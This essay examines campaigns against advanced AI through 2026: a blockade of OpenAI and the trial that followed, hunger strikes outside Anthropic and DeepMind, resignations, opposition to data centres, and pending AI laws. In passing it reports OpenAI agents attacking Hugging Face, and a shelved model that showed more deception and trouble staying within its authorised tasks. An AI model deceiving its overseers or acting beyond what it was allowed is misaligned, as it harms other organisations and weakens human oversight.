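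The organiser had taught at City College of San Francisco for about 40 years. In November 2025 she said there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, and asked what her listeners would do if they believed that. Critics taunt campaigners with the same question. She responded by using a chain and a padlock, which is at least some evidence that a sincere believer need not choose violence. Speaking from jail in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, she also gave surveillance, war, lost jobs and suicides as reasons for her protest.

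### California's necessity defence

The necessity defence holds that breaking the law was excusable because the defendant did it to prevent a greater harm. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), the state's model jury instruction, lists six things the defendant must prove. She must show that each is more likely than not, an easier standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required of the prosecution. Most of the six roughly correspond to premises of the consequentialist argument for radical action.

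| What the defendant must prove | Nearest premise | How the blockade fares |
|---|---|---|
| She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil | The danger is grave | Disputed, mainly over timing |
| She had no adequate legal alternative | Nothing less costly would do as well | Weak |
| Her acts did not create a greater danger than the one avoided | The measure would reduce the risk, at least in that it must not make things worse | Strong |
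| She actually believed the act necessary to prevent the harm | The measure would reduce the risk, as she saw it | Fairly strong |
| A reasonable person would have believed so too | The measure would reduce the risk, as a sensible outsider would see it | Weak |
| She did not substantially contribute to the emergency | The developers cause the danger | Strong |

The emergency requirement demands more than a grave danger. In a 2015 ruling quoted by the legal research service Alexi, the California Supreme Court said that the defendant must offer evidence of an emergency in which a greater harm is imminent. One to three years is a long time for an emergency, even when the predicted harm is the end of the world. A 5% chance of 8 billion deaths comes to 400 million expected deaths, but the instruction has no rule that lets a high expected death toll turn a distant or unlikely harm into an emergency.

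The lack of a legal alternative is probably even harder to prove. The organiser could have protested from the sidewalk. According to Lexplug's *People v. Miceli*, an appeal court upheld a judge's refusal to let the jury consider a necessity defence, partly because the defendant had not shown that complaining to the police would have been futile. Years of warnings about extinction had not stopped the companies from building, as Stop AI could point out, but this shows only that lawful methods had not yet succeeded. The organiser needed a reason to think that those methods were inadequate and that blocking a door for a few hours would be more effective.

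Others have since tried further lawful routes. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) reports that in November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to freeze the development of the most advanced AI. The suit may fail, and campaigners in February 2025 would have had less evidence to put before a judge. But it seeks what the blockade sought and covers five companies at once, so success would leave rivals less room to take over the work. Campaigners also had much more lobbying left to try. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that briefs lawmakers, told Democracy Now! that most people he talks to in Congress have not heard about the danger and are often very concerned. If he is right, many legislators had never heard the campaigners' case, so they could not have rejected it.

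Nobody seems to doubt that the organiser was sincere. But she had to believe that news of the blockade would move people to act, that they would act in time, and that a lawful protest would not have moved them. A reasonable person might share her fear and still doubt each of those claims. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), which arose from a protest at a tax office over American policy in El Salvador, a federal appeals court ruled out the necessity defence for people who break a law that is not itself the object of their protest. California's courts need not follow that ruling on state crimes, but it shows that judges may have little sympathy for a defence that depends on the protest's effect on public opinion.

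The case for the blockade is much stronger when it comes to the danger it created. A chained door could trap somebody in a fire, but that risk is tiny compared with the one she hoped to avert. She also meets the requirement of not having contributed to the emergency. A developer who argued that it had to build superintelligence before somebody worse did would struggle to meet that requirement, since its own work is part of the race.

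The premise that only results count is not part of the instruction. According to the council's notes, people who try to interfere with someone else's constitutional right, such as demonstrators at an abortion clinic, cannot use the defence, however much good they think they are doing. Nor does the defence depend on the outcome. A defendant who reasonably believed that her act was necessary can be acquitted even if it achieved nothing, and one who saved lives through a reckless guess can be convicted.

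### What the jury decided

Before the trial, Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that the organiser's lawyer would argue necessity. The defence also wanted Sam Altman to testify about the dangers, and had subpoenaed him while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. The court quashed the subpoena in December 2025, but the organiser hoped to reissue it. She expected the trial to last about ten days if the judge allowed the necessity defence, and less if he did not.

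If a defendant asks for the necessity defence, the judge has to put it to the jury only when there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept it. It is unclear whether Judge Michael Begert put it to the jury in this case. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), an Israeli report on the case, says that the jury was not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law, which suggests that jurors at least heard the argument. They also heard from Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, whose expertise has no bearing on whether somebody trespassed. But judges often settle the jury instructions after the witnesses have finished, so his testimony does not show that the jurors could acquit the defendant on grounds of necessity.

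No detailed public account exists of what Russell told the jury. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* names him as the expert witness and quotes the organiser as surprised that the jury convicted her after hearing him. ABC News reported that at a separate trial, over Elon Musk's dispute with OpenAI, he said the first company to build artificial general intelligence would gain a very big and growing lead over everyone else. If he told the Stop AI jury something similar, it would have supported her claim that the danger was grave but weakened her claim that a blockade could help, because companies competing for such a lead have strong reason to carry on when a rival is held up.

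The jury convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Her lawyer said the judge then dismissed the count of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues" (free speech protections). Some later reports still list that count among her convictions. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, but she had to serve only seven because each day served counts as two. He also ordered her to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

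District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said that the verdict rejected the notion that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". Jenkins was reading a lot into the verdict. If the judge gave no instruction on necessity, the jurors decided only whether the defendant had committed the offences, and she had hardly denied what she did. If the judge did give one, she could have lost on any of the defence's six requirements, so even a juror who thought that AI may well kill everyone could have convicted her.

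The jurors had to decide whether each requirement was more likely than not to be met, which makes the verdict an even poorer guide to what they thought of the danger. A juror who is 95% sure of five requirements and 45% sure of the sixth must reject the defence, while one who is 51% sure of each must accept it. Yet if the requirements are independent, the first juror puts the chance that all six hold at about 35%, and the second at less than 2%.

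Stop AI had said that this would be the first time a jury of normal people considered the extinction threat from AI. An acquittal would have been just as hard to interpret. According to the council's notes, the necessity defense reflects a "public policy decision not to punish" somebody who has committed a crime. A court may have good reason to punish trespass whatever the cause, because otherwise it would have to decide which protesters' fears are justified. That is a separate question from whether this protester was right to sit there, and courts have convicted many civil rights demonstrators whom most people now admire.

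### From OpenAI's doors to City Hall

The prosecution brought the blockade more attention than Stop AI had attracted by itself. When about 20 members held a press conference an hour before a court hearing, Gazetteer SF was the only outlet that came in response to the group's press release. After the organiser went to jail in August 2026, Democracy Now! broadcast her voice and newspapers abroad covered her story. The physicist Max Tegmark called the trial farcical because a 69-year-old woman was going to jail while chief executives who said their products might cause extinction were not.

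She seems to have been the first person sentenced to jail for protesting against AI. Much of this coverage called her the first person jailed for it, but one of her co-defendants had already spent time in the same jail in December 2025, after he allegedly broke a judge's order by protesting at OpenAI again.

*AI Safety Protester Jailed* (Khan, 2026) condemns the protester's imprisonment and urges the authorities not to punish peaceful activists disproportionately. The protester had faced up to a year in jail and had guessed that she would get about 30 days. Her sentence was lighter than it might have been, but still severe enough to make news. If a blockade works mainly through publicity, a court that wanted to limit Stop AI's publicity would have done better to fine her.

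It is much harder to say whether the audience changed its mind. Khan reports that in the same period Senator Bernie Sanders asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause, and more than 13,000 researchers and technology workers called for international coordination to slow development. OpenAI's agents had recently attacked Hugging Face. Any of these events would have done more to make people worry about AI than a week in jail, and the organiser's story may have received so much coverage because people were already worried.

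*Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, by the political scientist Holdo (2026), defends her on other grounds. Holdo argues that citizens have a responsibility to disrupt, and that scholars of democracy agree that protest is indispensable to democracy. He cites Clarissa Hayward's idea that disruption forces people to confront facts they have preferred to ignore. This supports a valuable general right to disruptive protest, but it would equally support a blockade by people who want faster AI. Hayward's idea also fits OpenAI poorly, because Altman had been talking about extinction since 2015 and his company's neighbours are probably among the people best informed on the subject. Ignorance is a bigger problem among the legislators whom Leahy describes.

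The Stop AI organiser said the group had begun to shift its focus from company executives to City Hall even before the judge ordered her to keep away from OpenAI, because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". She hoped to start with Rafael Mandelman, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors, whom she knew from City College.

The change makes sense on the group's premises, because a law can bind all the companies in its territory. San Francisco's supervisors cannot ban superintelligence in Texas or China, so the gain is modest until a campaign reaches a national government. Other protesters have chosen similar targets. Khan reports that more than 30 student activists occupied a building in Washington that houses an OpenAI lobbying office. Police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. The activists complained about jobs, water and political influence, all of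 which politicians can address.

### The hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In September 2025, a defendant awaiting trial over the blockade began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He demanded that Dario Amodei meet him, acknowledge the existential risk from AI and call for an end to its development. Amodei did not respond. The man ended the strike after 30 days because, he said, his "body was beginning to shut down". For comparison, the ten Irish republican prisoners who died on hunger strike in 1981 survived between 46 and 73 days.

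Some of the demands would have been much easier for Amodei to meet than others. A meeting would have taken an hour of his time. He had already acknowledged the risk in public, so the protesters had little left to gain on that point. Calling for an end to development would have meant opposing his own company's business, and Anthropic's rivals could have ignored him.

Two campaigners also fasted outside Google DeepMind's offices in London that month, one for about a week and the other for a little over two weeks. They made a cleverer demand, which was for Demis Hassabis to say that DeepMind would stop if the other leading companies did the same. Such a promise would not require a company to do anything unless its rivals also made it, and it addresses the worry that others would take over the work. If every company made it, each would lose its main excuse for continuing. Hassabis did not make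 the promise while they were fasting.

The hunger strikes received news coverage, and Gazetteer SF cites the one at Anthropic as an example of the higher-profile protests that account for most of Stop AI's scattered coverage. Neither company is known to have changed its plans because of the strikes.

### Persuasion and pressure

People disagree about whether a hunger strike is an argument or a threat. Most hunger strikes are to some degree both, because they persuade by giving others a reason to believe something and coerce by making whoever refuses the demands worse off.

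A hunger strike is good evidence of sincerity. It shows people who have never taken talk of extinction seriously that somebody is willing to starve over it, and it makes it hard to accuse campaigners of not meaning what they say. But the main doubt was whether the campaigners were right. People have starved for mistaken causes, and a month without food doesn't show that superintelligence is close or that it would be hostile. Amodei in particular learned very little, since he already knew the arguments and employed people who believed them. The fast was more likely to influence his staff, who walked past the hunger striker on their way to work.

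A hunger strike puts pressure on its target because the striker may die and people may blame the target. Governments are vulnerable to this when the striker is a prisoner, because they have custody of him and must decide whether to feed him by force. Anthropic had no such duty to a man on the pavement who could go home at any time. He also threatened nothing that belonged to Amodei. Unlike a blackmailer, a hunger striker threatens to harm himself rather than his target, and he leaves the target to decide how to feel about it. Most people think he has a right to do that, so even a coercive hunger strike does not raise the objections that apply to an attack.

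Yielding to the hunger strike could still be a mistake. If Anthropic changed its policy for anyone prepared to starve, someone who wanted a cure for his dying child could go on hunger strike to demand faster AI development. The company would then be rewarding determination, which people on every side can show about equally. This is a reason to refuse the demand to end development, but a much weaker reason to refuse a meeting. Listening to a critic doesn't commit the company to anything, and a chief executive who has himself warned of catastrophe might be expected to make time for it.

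Almost all the direct harm of a hunger strike falls on the striker, who has agreed to it, but others may be harmed too. According to KQED, the man who fasted outside Anthropic had left two teenage children in Miami when he moved to California to campaign, and said he was doing it to guarantee them a future. If he had died, they would have suffered for a protest they did not choose. His death would have brought far more publicity, but it might also have inspired imitators, and the movement would have lost one of its most committed members, so he was right to stop.

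### Coxon's resignation

An employee who resigns also makes a sacrifice, and knows some things that a protester outside does not. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), he warned that AI could cause human extinction and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The newsletter also describes a surge of public attention to the risk. Holdo attributes the resignation to Anthropic's lack of accountability.

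Other developers supported Coxon. Holdo reports that one of them, who monitored AI agents for OpenAI, suggested a 70% risk of extinction unless governments regulated seriously and the laboratories slowed down together. Senior researchers also publicly backed Coxon's warning. These people named Coxon in their responses, so the effect of his departure is easier to trace than that of the blockade or the hunger strikes. Many of them already held such views, so he probably changed their public statements more than their opinions.

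A resignation is persuasive because the person gives up money and status. But Anthropic has a large staff, and the first employee to leave in protest is likely to be among the most alarmed. Anyone weighing his testimony should also count the colleagues who saw much of the same evidence and stayed, though some of them stayed for the salary and others were worried too. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, warned of extinction but judged current models to be low-risk, and kept his job. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also appealed to the government without resigning first.

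### Whether cautious people should stay

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The usual reply is that if safety-minded staff left, people who worry less about safety would make the decisions. Both positions rest on guesses about how much influence safety-minded staff have.

Staying at an AI company is most useful where cautious people win some of the arguments, and least useful where the company routinely overrules them. A nine-member committee might vote five to four to delay a dangerous model. If one of the five resigns in protest and the company replaces her with someone who favours release, the majority flips and the model is released. If the committee had instead voted seven to two for release, the resignation of one of the two dissenters would not change the decision, so nothing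 would offset the benefit of what she told the public afterwards.

There is some evidence that employees who argue for caution inside AI companies sometimes succeed. OpenAI paused part of its development after the Hugging Face incident, and someone inside the company had to argue for the pause or at least agree to it. But the accident was very public and may have forced the decision, whoever was making it. Outsiders rarely see how these decisions are made. Employees do, but their high pay gives them a reason to overrate their own influence.

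Staying can also do harm. A safety researcher who makes a model more reliable makes it easier to sell, and her presence reassures regulators and recruits that the company is responsible. If she does this for years while losing every argument, she may not be slowing development at all. But if superintelligence is coming anyway, the world would surely want people who understand alignment to work directly on the most advanced models. Universities and government testing bodies can employ some of them, but may not get full access to those models.

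The effect of resignations also depends on how many people leave. The companies could absorb one resignation far more easily than a mass departure, which governments would also find hard to ignore. Between the two is an awkward range in which enough cautious people have left for their side to lose close votes, but too few to slow the company down. Bengio addressed his appeal to everybody at once, which is the right way to avoid that range, but each reader had to decide alone, and those who took it most seriously were probably the people whose votes were needed inside the companies.

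Employees could reduce the problem by pledging to resign if a given number of colleagues did, or if the company crossed a line they had named beforehand. Until then they would keep their votes, and managers would have a reason to listen to them. But managers have to believe the threat, and a few resignations like Coxon's may help convince them.

### Costs and traceable effects

All three methods put most of the cost on the people who chose them. They differ more in what anybody can show for it.

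| Measure | Who bore the cost | Response of the company | What followed that can be traced to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade of OpenAI | The protesters, through arrest, jail and legal penalties; police and courts, through their time | Called the police | A trial with an AI expert as witness, and international coverage of the jail term |
| Hunger strikes | The strikers and perhaps their families | No reply from Amodei and no commitment from Hassabis | Press coverage |
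| Coxon's resignation | Coxon, and Anthropic to the extent that he was hard to replace | Anthropic's head of alignment science publicly estimated the risk | Supportive statements by other researchers and a surge of attention |

The size of the sacrifice seems to have had little to do with the result. The month-long hunger strike was the most dangerous of these actions and produced the fewest visible results. Coxon could get a hearing because he had worked at Anthropic, the company he was criticising, and journalists could present his departure as news about it. The hunger striker and the blockaders were outsiders repeating a warning that the companies' own leaders had already given.

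Timing may explain part of the difference. The fasts took place in 2025, before OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and Coxon resigned a couple of months after that attack. A hunger strike or a resignation might have been better received in September 2026 than in September 2025. With only one or two cases of each kind, all at different times, nobody can separate the effect of the method from the effect of the public mood.

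None of these blockades, hunger strikes or resignations is known to have slowed AI development. When the four nonprofits went to court in November 2026, they were still asking for a freeze at five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The protests and resignations did so little direct harm that even a slight reduction in the risk from AI would have outweighed it, so they are far easier to defend than violence. But they could also have increased the risk slightly, for instance by annoying people who might otherwise have supported regulation. Researchers have looked for such effects from disruptive climate protests by polling the public before and after, but Stop AI's blockade was probably too small for a poll to detect any.

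## Campaigns against data centres and for limits on AI

Residents who object to new data centres have had more visible success than the people who blockaded OpenAI or went on hunger strike outside Anthropic. They have used petitions, lawsuits and votes to make developers abandon some projects and postpone others. AI companies train and run their models on the many computers in data centres, so this opposition could slow AI development if it reduced the total supply of computing. Justifying violence also requires showing that nothing less harmful would work as well, which is hard to do while residents are getting results at zoning meetings.

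### The growth of local opposition

Most of the figures come from Data Center Watch, a tracking project funded by the company 10a Labs (Exponent, 2025). Its first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, examined 28 states and found 142 opposition groups. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 UPDATE* put the total at 188 by the middle of 2025, and Fortune (2026) put it at 396 by the end of that year. Data Center Watch counted 833 groups in early 2026, more than double the total three months earlier.

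The number of affected projects rose too. At least 48 were blocked or delayed in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and Data Center Watch's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* puts their value at $156 billion or more. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counts 75 in the first quarter of 2026 alone. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch's latest figures, for the second quarter, were lower.

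| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion | 142 |
| April to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | 188 |
| All of 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | 396 |
| January to March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | 833 |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | 843 |

Some of the growth in the number of groups probably came from a wider search, since the researchers began with 28 states and now find groups in every state except Hawaii. The fall in the second quarter of 2026 is also hard to interpret, because the 45 projects were still more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period.

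*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives third-quarter figures from a different tracker, Relae, which counts only cancellations. By Relae's count, community opposition stopped 16 projects worth an estimated $64 billion, up from seven projects a year earlier. Local governments refused permission for seven of the 16 and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five.

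Governments have also begun to act before anyone proposes a project. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026 at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes an Arkansas county that cited its limited water supply and banned new data centres until the end of 2031, although no developer had proposed one. New York has a year-long statewide moratorium on the largest facilities. In November, voters supported a ban or a pause in 38 of 41 local ballot measures, according to an early Ballotpedia count cited in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026).

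Hardly any of this opposition is about extinction. The most common reasons Data Center Watch found were higher electricity bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space. Fortune (2026) reported in June that only 8% of Americans who oppose data centres live near one, so opposition has clearly spread beyond the neighbours. But few Americans live near a data centre, and we can't tell from this figure whether those who do are more or less hostile than everyone else.

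### How a project comes to count as delayed

Data Center Watch classes a project as delayed when something has disrupted its original timeline but the developer is still seeking approval. The cause might be a lawsuit, a longer review or a temporary refusal. The definition sets no minimum delay, so a project delayed by two months adds its whole value to the total, as does one delayed by two years.

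The first report lists every project in its headline figure of $64 billion. Delayed projects made up $46 billion of that, and more than half of the $46 billion was a single $24.7 billion development in Prince William County, Virginia, whose opponents were challenging its rezoning in court. Two other projects, in Midlothian, Virginia, and Fort Worth, Texas, stayed on the list after local authorities had voted to approve them. Both still had obstacles to clear, but readers who saw only the total for "blocked or delayed" projects would probably not guess that it included approved ones.

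Data Center Watch counted the remaining $18 billion as blocked, and $14 billion of that was one project in Arizona. Its developer, Tract, withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar project nearby three months later. NewsNation's *Cities starting to push back against data centers* reports that the replacement is going ahead. Data Center Watch treats a new proposal on a nearby site as a separate project, so it still counts the original as blocked. A $500 million project in Virginia also came back on the same site, with a building a third of the size. Without these two, the blocked projects total about $3.3 billion, or 5% of the headline figure.

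Based on Relae's figures, the later totals may contain a larger share of real cancellations. Data Center Watch warns against attributing every delay to opposition, because projects also stall over power supplies, financing incentives and market conditions. It sells detailed reports on political risk, so it has a commercial reason to regard the opposition as important.

### Where the building goes

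A town can refuse a data centre, but it usually can't stop the developer from building elsewhere. Kump describes how the planning commission in Boulder City, Nevada, voted six to one in May 2026 against moving a proposed data centre forward on city land. In June the federal Bureau of Land Management approved a data centre on public land nearby, and in July the developer withdrew its application to the city. The bureau is considering at least 35 applications related to data centres in six Western states. West Virginia has gone further and exempted certified data centres from local zoning and noise rules.

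Some projects go ahead at their original site despite local opposition. Fortune reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre and that construction began weeks later.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells forecasts of the data-centre build-out, has tried to estimate how much capacity local restrictions delay. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports the firm's October figures. About 21 gigawatts of planned data centres lay in areas with a moratorium (one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor), but only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. Most of the moratoriums did not cover the relevant site or permit, or would end before the developer needed the approval. SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027.

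SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest, since its customers want to hear about growth. Its October estimate left out a state-level freeze in Texas. Still, its project-by-project method suits the question better than adding up the value of every project that has met resistance.

### Whether fewer data centres would lower the risk

The largest American technology companies planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, most of it on data centres, according to Fortune. That annual figure can't be compared directly with the value of blocked projects, whose costs are spread over several years, so capacity is a better measure. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts that the world will add more than 50 gigawatts in 2027. The 2.3 gigawatts are less than 5% of that.

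The arithmetic used for closing a laboratory also gives a rough estimate of how much delaying data centres could slow AI progress. If progress were proportional to new capacity and none of the lost capacity moved elsewhere, a year's progress would take about 18 days longer. If 90% of it moved, the delay would be under two days. Both figures are too high, because delayed data centres eventually open and existing ones keep running.

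The effect could also be zero. Eliahou Ontiveros and his co-authors think that chips may become the main shortage in 2027 and 2028. A company with more data centre space than chips loses no computing power when a town rejects a data centre, because it can put the chips elsewhere. If space is scarcer than chips, a rejection does reduce computing power, but the company still chooses what to cut. It might turn away customers to protect the training of its next model, the work that people who fear extinction most want to slow.

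The case for expecting an effect from 2028 is stronger. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, expect the United States to add 62.2 gigawatts that year, and builders have not started on most of it. Texas accounts for nearly 30%. Its environmental regulator stopped issuing permits to data centres in September 2026, under a Republican governor who had recently called the state the epicentre of AI development. His elected successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January and has promised a moratorium until the legislature passes protections for residents. Barkin and colleagues calculate that a freeze would last about eight months if it ran to the end of the legislative session, and nearly a year if it ran until new rules took effect.

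If every Texan project due in 2028 were delayed by eight months, about 18 gigawatts would arrive late, several times the amount that local moratoriums have delayed. This is an extreme assumption, since many projects already have their permits. But a lawful campaign has some chance of causing such a delay, which is unusual for a delay this large, and no attack on an AI company has caused one of nearly that size.

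The campaigns could also change what politicians will support. A legislator who has learned that voters dislike data centres may be more willing to listen to a warning about superintelligence. But residents who want lower bills will be satisfied once they get them. Developers have begun to offer credits towards household electricity costs, and OpenAI now promises to pay for grid upgrades and sign no secret deals with local officials. These concessions remove reasons to oppose data centres without making superintelligence any safer, so people who fear extinction would be unwise to count on allies whom the companies can win over with cheaper electricity.

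A town council's refusal to allow a data centre can make things slightly worse if construction moves to places with weaker oversight. The proposed national ban would at least also restrict exports of AI chips, which town councils cannot do.

### Laws, bills and talks in December 2026

Some lawful measures directly target the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). At its April revenue, Anthropic would earn $1 million in about 18 minutes. An Illinois law also takes effect in January and will require annual independent audits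 from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

These laws make dangerous work easier to see, but they don't limit how powerful a model may be. Three proposals in Congress, none of which has passed, would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

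| Proposal | Main difference | Weakness for someone who fears extinction |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Creates a regulator and evaluations | The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before an advanced model is released | A model can be dangerous before its release |
| SAFE AI Act | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow | Still a discussion draft, and most measures would take 18 months to start |

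A rule that applies only when a model is released would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they ran on experimental models that OpenAI was still testing. Evaluators inside the company could at least have noticed, which is a reason for campaigners to prefer the SAFE AI Act. The Act would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm other people.

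An American law cannot bind Chinese companies, so talks between the two governments also matter. Axios reported in September 2026 that they had agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account called for AI to remain under human control. This is far short of an enforced international ban, but it is more than campaigners could have pointed to a year earlier.

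American public opinion favours restraint. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

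Polls about concern are weak evidence of what people would give up to slow AI development, because respondents can say they are concerned without giving anything up. Opposition to data centres is somewhat stronger evidence, because refusing one can mean losing jobs and tax revenue. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that 59% of Americans oppose having one in their community. Kump cites an AP survey of the November electorate in which about three in four did. By September, Data Center Watch had found only limited evidence that the issue decided elections.

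### The complaint that lawful routes are too slow or captured

Someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years can reasonably find this timetable frightening. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on 1 January 2027, most of its provisions would take effect in mid-2028. By then builders would have finished most of the data centres now under construction, and companies would have trained new models in them. Roughly three-quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 leading states is already under construction, according to Barkin and colleagues.

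The industry also helps to write the rules. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already under discussion. To block a model, the government would have had to convince a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, which is hard to prove when nobody knows when the danger will come. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. In West Virginia, the senate voted 32 to 1 for the law that took decisions about data centres away from the state's towns.

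But the industry loses fairly often. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of its bill that deals with state laws. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply to the largest developers, and the proposals in Congress would leave the stronger laws in place. Texas stopped issuing permits although it is the largest market in the country. Voters in Warrenton, Virginia, removed every council member who had supported an Amazon data centre. A system captured by the industry would not produce all of these results, although it might well produce a FRONTIER Act without binding standards.

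Companies sometimes hold back without a law requiring it. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) says that OpenAI cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The company's head of safety said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Giving up a finished product costs a company money and lets rivals get ahead, so the cancellation is better evidence of restraint than a public statement about risk.

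OpenAI's decision to shelve the model doesn't show that restraint will last. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results itself. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the public delay was short, and nothing suggests that research stopped in the meantime. Shelving one unreliable model may be partly ordinary quality control, but safety researchers had warned about the reported faults for years, and testing for them was a milder measure than radical action that worked at least once.

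Campaigners would still have to wait for a law after an attack, because a ban would have to pass the same Congress despite opposition from the same lobbyists. Anyone who argues for violence because Congress moves too slowly therefore also needs a reason to believe that an attack would make it move faster.

### The councillor's home and the ransacked laboratory

The Indianapolis councillor whose home was the scene of a shooting in April 2026 had supported a data centre. Anger about the project is an obvious possible motive, but the councillor's support does not establish it. Even if that was the motive, the shooting may have had nothing to do with superintelligence. People can hate a data centre for its noise or its effect on their bills without believing that AI threatens extinction, so it would be a mistake to count the case as evidence of what that belief leads people to do.

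Milder measures were probably more plainly available against councillors than against any other target, because voters can remove councillors from office without frightening their families. In June 2023, voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two officials who had supported a $100 million data centre, and the new board cancelled the project the following month. Voters in Warrenton waited for the next election.

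In September 2026 intruders ransacked an AI laboratory. They may have been motivated by fear of extinction, anger about jobs, a personal grudge or theft, and we cannot determine which from the damage alone. The ransacking should not count for or against people who warn about superintelligence unless there is evidence that the intruders shared their beliefs. There is also no sign that it achieved what the lawful measures were failing to achieve. OpenAI shelved its model in the same month, but gave the results of its own tests as the reason.

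The effect of such incidents on the lawful campaigns is uncertain. After the Indianapolis shooting, the number of opposition groups rose by only ten in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 437 in the first, and the number of projects blocked or delayed fell by 40%. The violence may have discredited the movement, but state legislatures were also ending their sessions in those months, which removed one of the main occasions for organising. Small groups also tend to form around a particular project, so their number depends on how many new projects developers announce.

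The shooting did not ruin the campaigns. Cancellations in the third quarter were more than double the previous year's, and seven months after the shooting voters approved nearly all the local measures against data centres. The campaigns might have done even better without the violence, or it might have made no difference, because most residents were thinking about their own town and may never have heard of the councillor. The campaigns' critics had other accusations to make anyway. By September President Trump was calling the opposition a "China PR thing", which experts told PolitiFact was an exaggeration.

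## Violent and nonviolent protest in past movements

One shooting or firebombing is weak evidence of how violence affects a campaign. Researchers who study older movements can compare hundreds of protests, but protests break out where people are already angry, so the anger rather than the protest may explain a later change in opinion. The better studies have ways of separating the two. None of them concerns AI, though, and most of their evidence on violence comes from riots and insurgencies, not lone attackers.

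### Rain and the election of 1968

In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) examined how Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 affected newspapers, Congress and voters. He measured their effect on voters by the Democratic share of the presidential vote in each county, because by 1964 the Democrats had become the party of civil rights. He counted a county as exposed to a protest if it had taken place within 100 miles in the two years before an election. In counties at least 90% white, exposure to nonviolent protest was associated with a rise of about 1.6 percentage points in the Democratic share, and exposure to violent protest with a fall of 2.2 to 5.4 points.

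Wasow compared each county with itself over several elections, which removes the effect of any constant difference between counties. But the counties near riots might have been turning against the Democrats anyway, so he also used the weather. After the assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, 137 violent protests broke out around the country. Fewer people go out when it rains, and a wet week in April should not otherwise affect an election in November. Rain therefore helped determine, roughly at random, which places had a riot.

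The calculation has two steps. Wasow first estimated how much the rain in the week after the assassination reduced a county's chance of being near a riot. He then compared how the vote changed in counties where the weather had made a riot more likely and counties where it had made one less likely. In its simplest form, the method comes down to a division:

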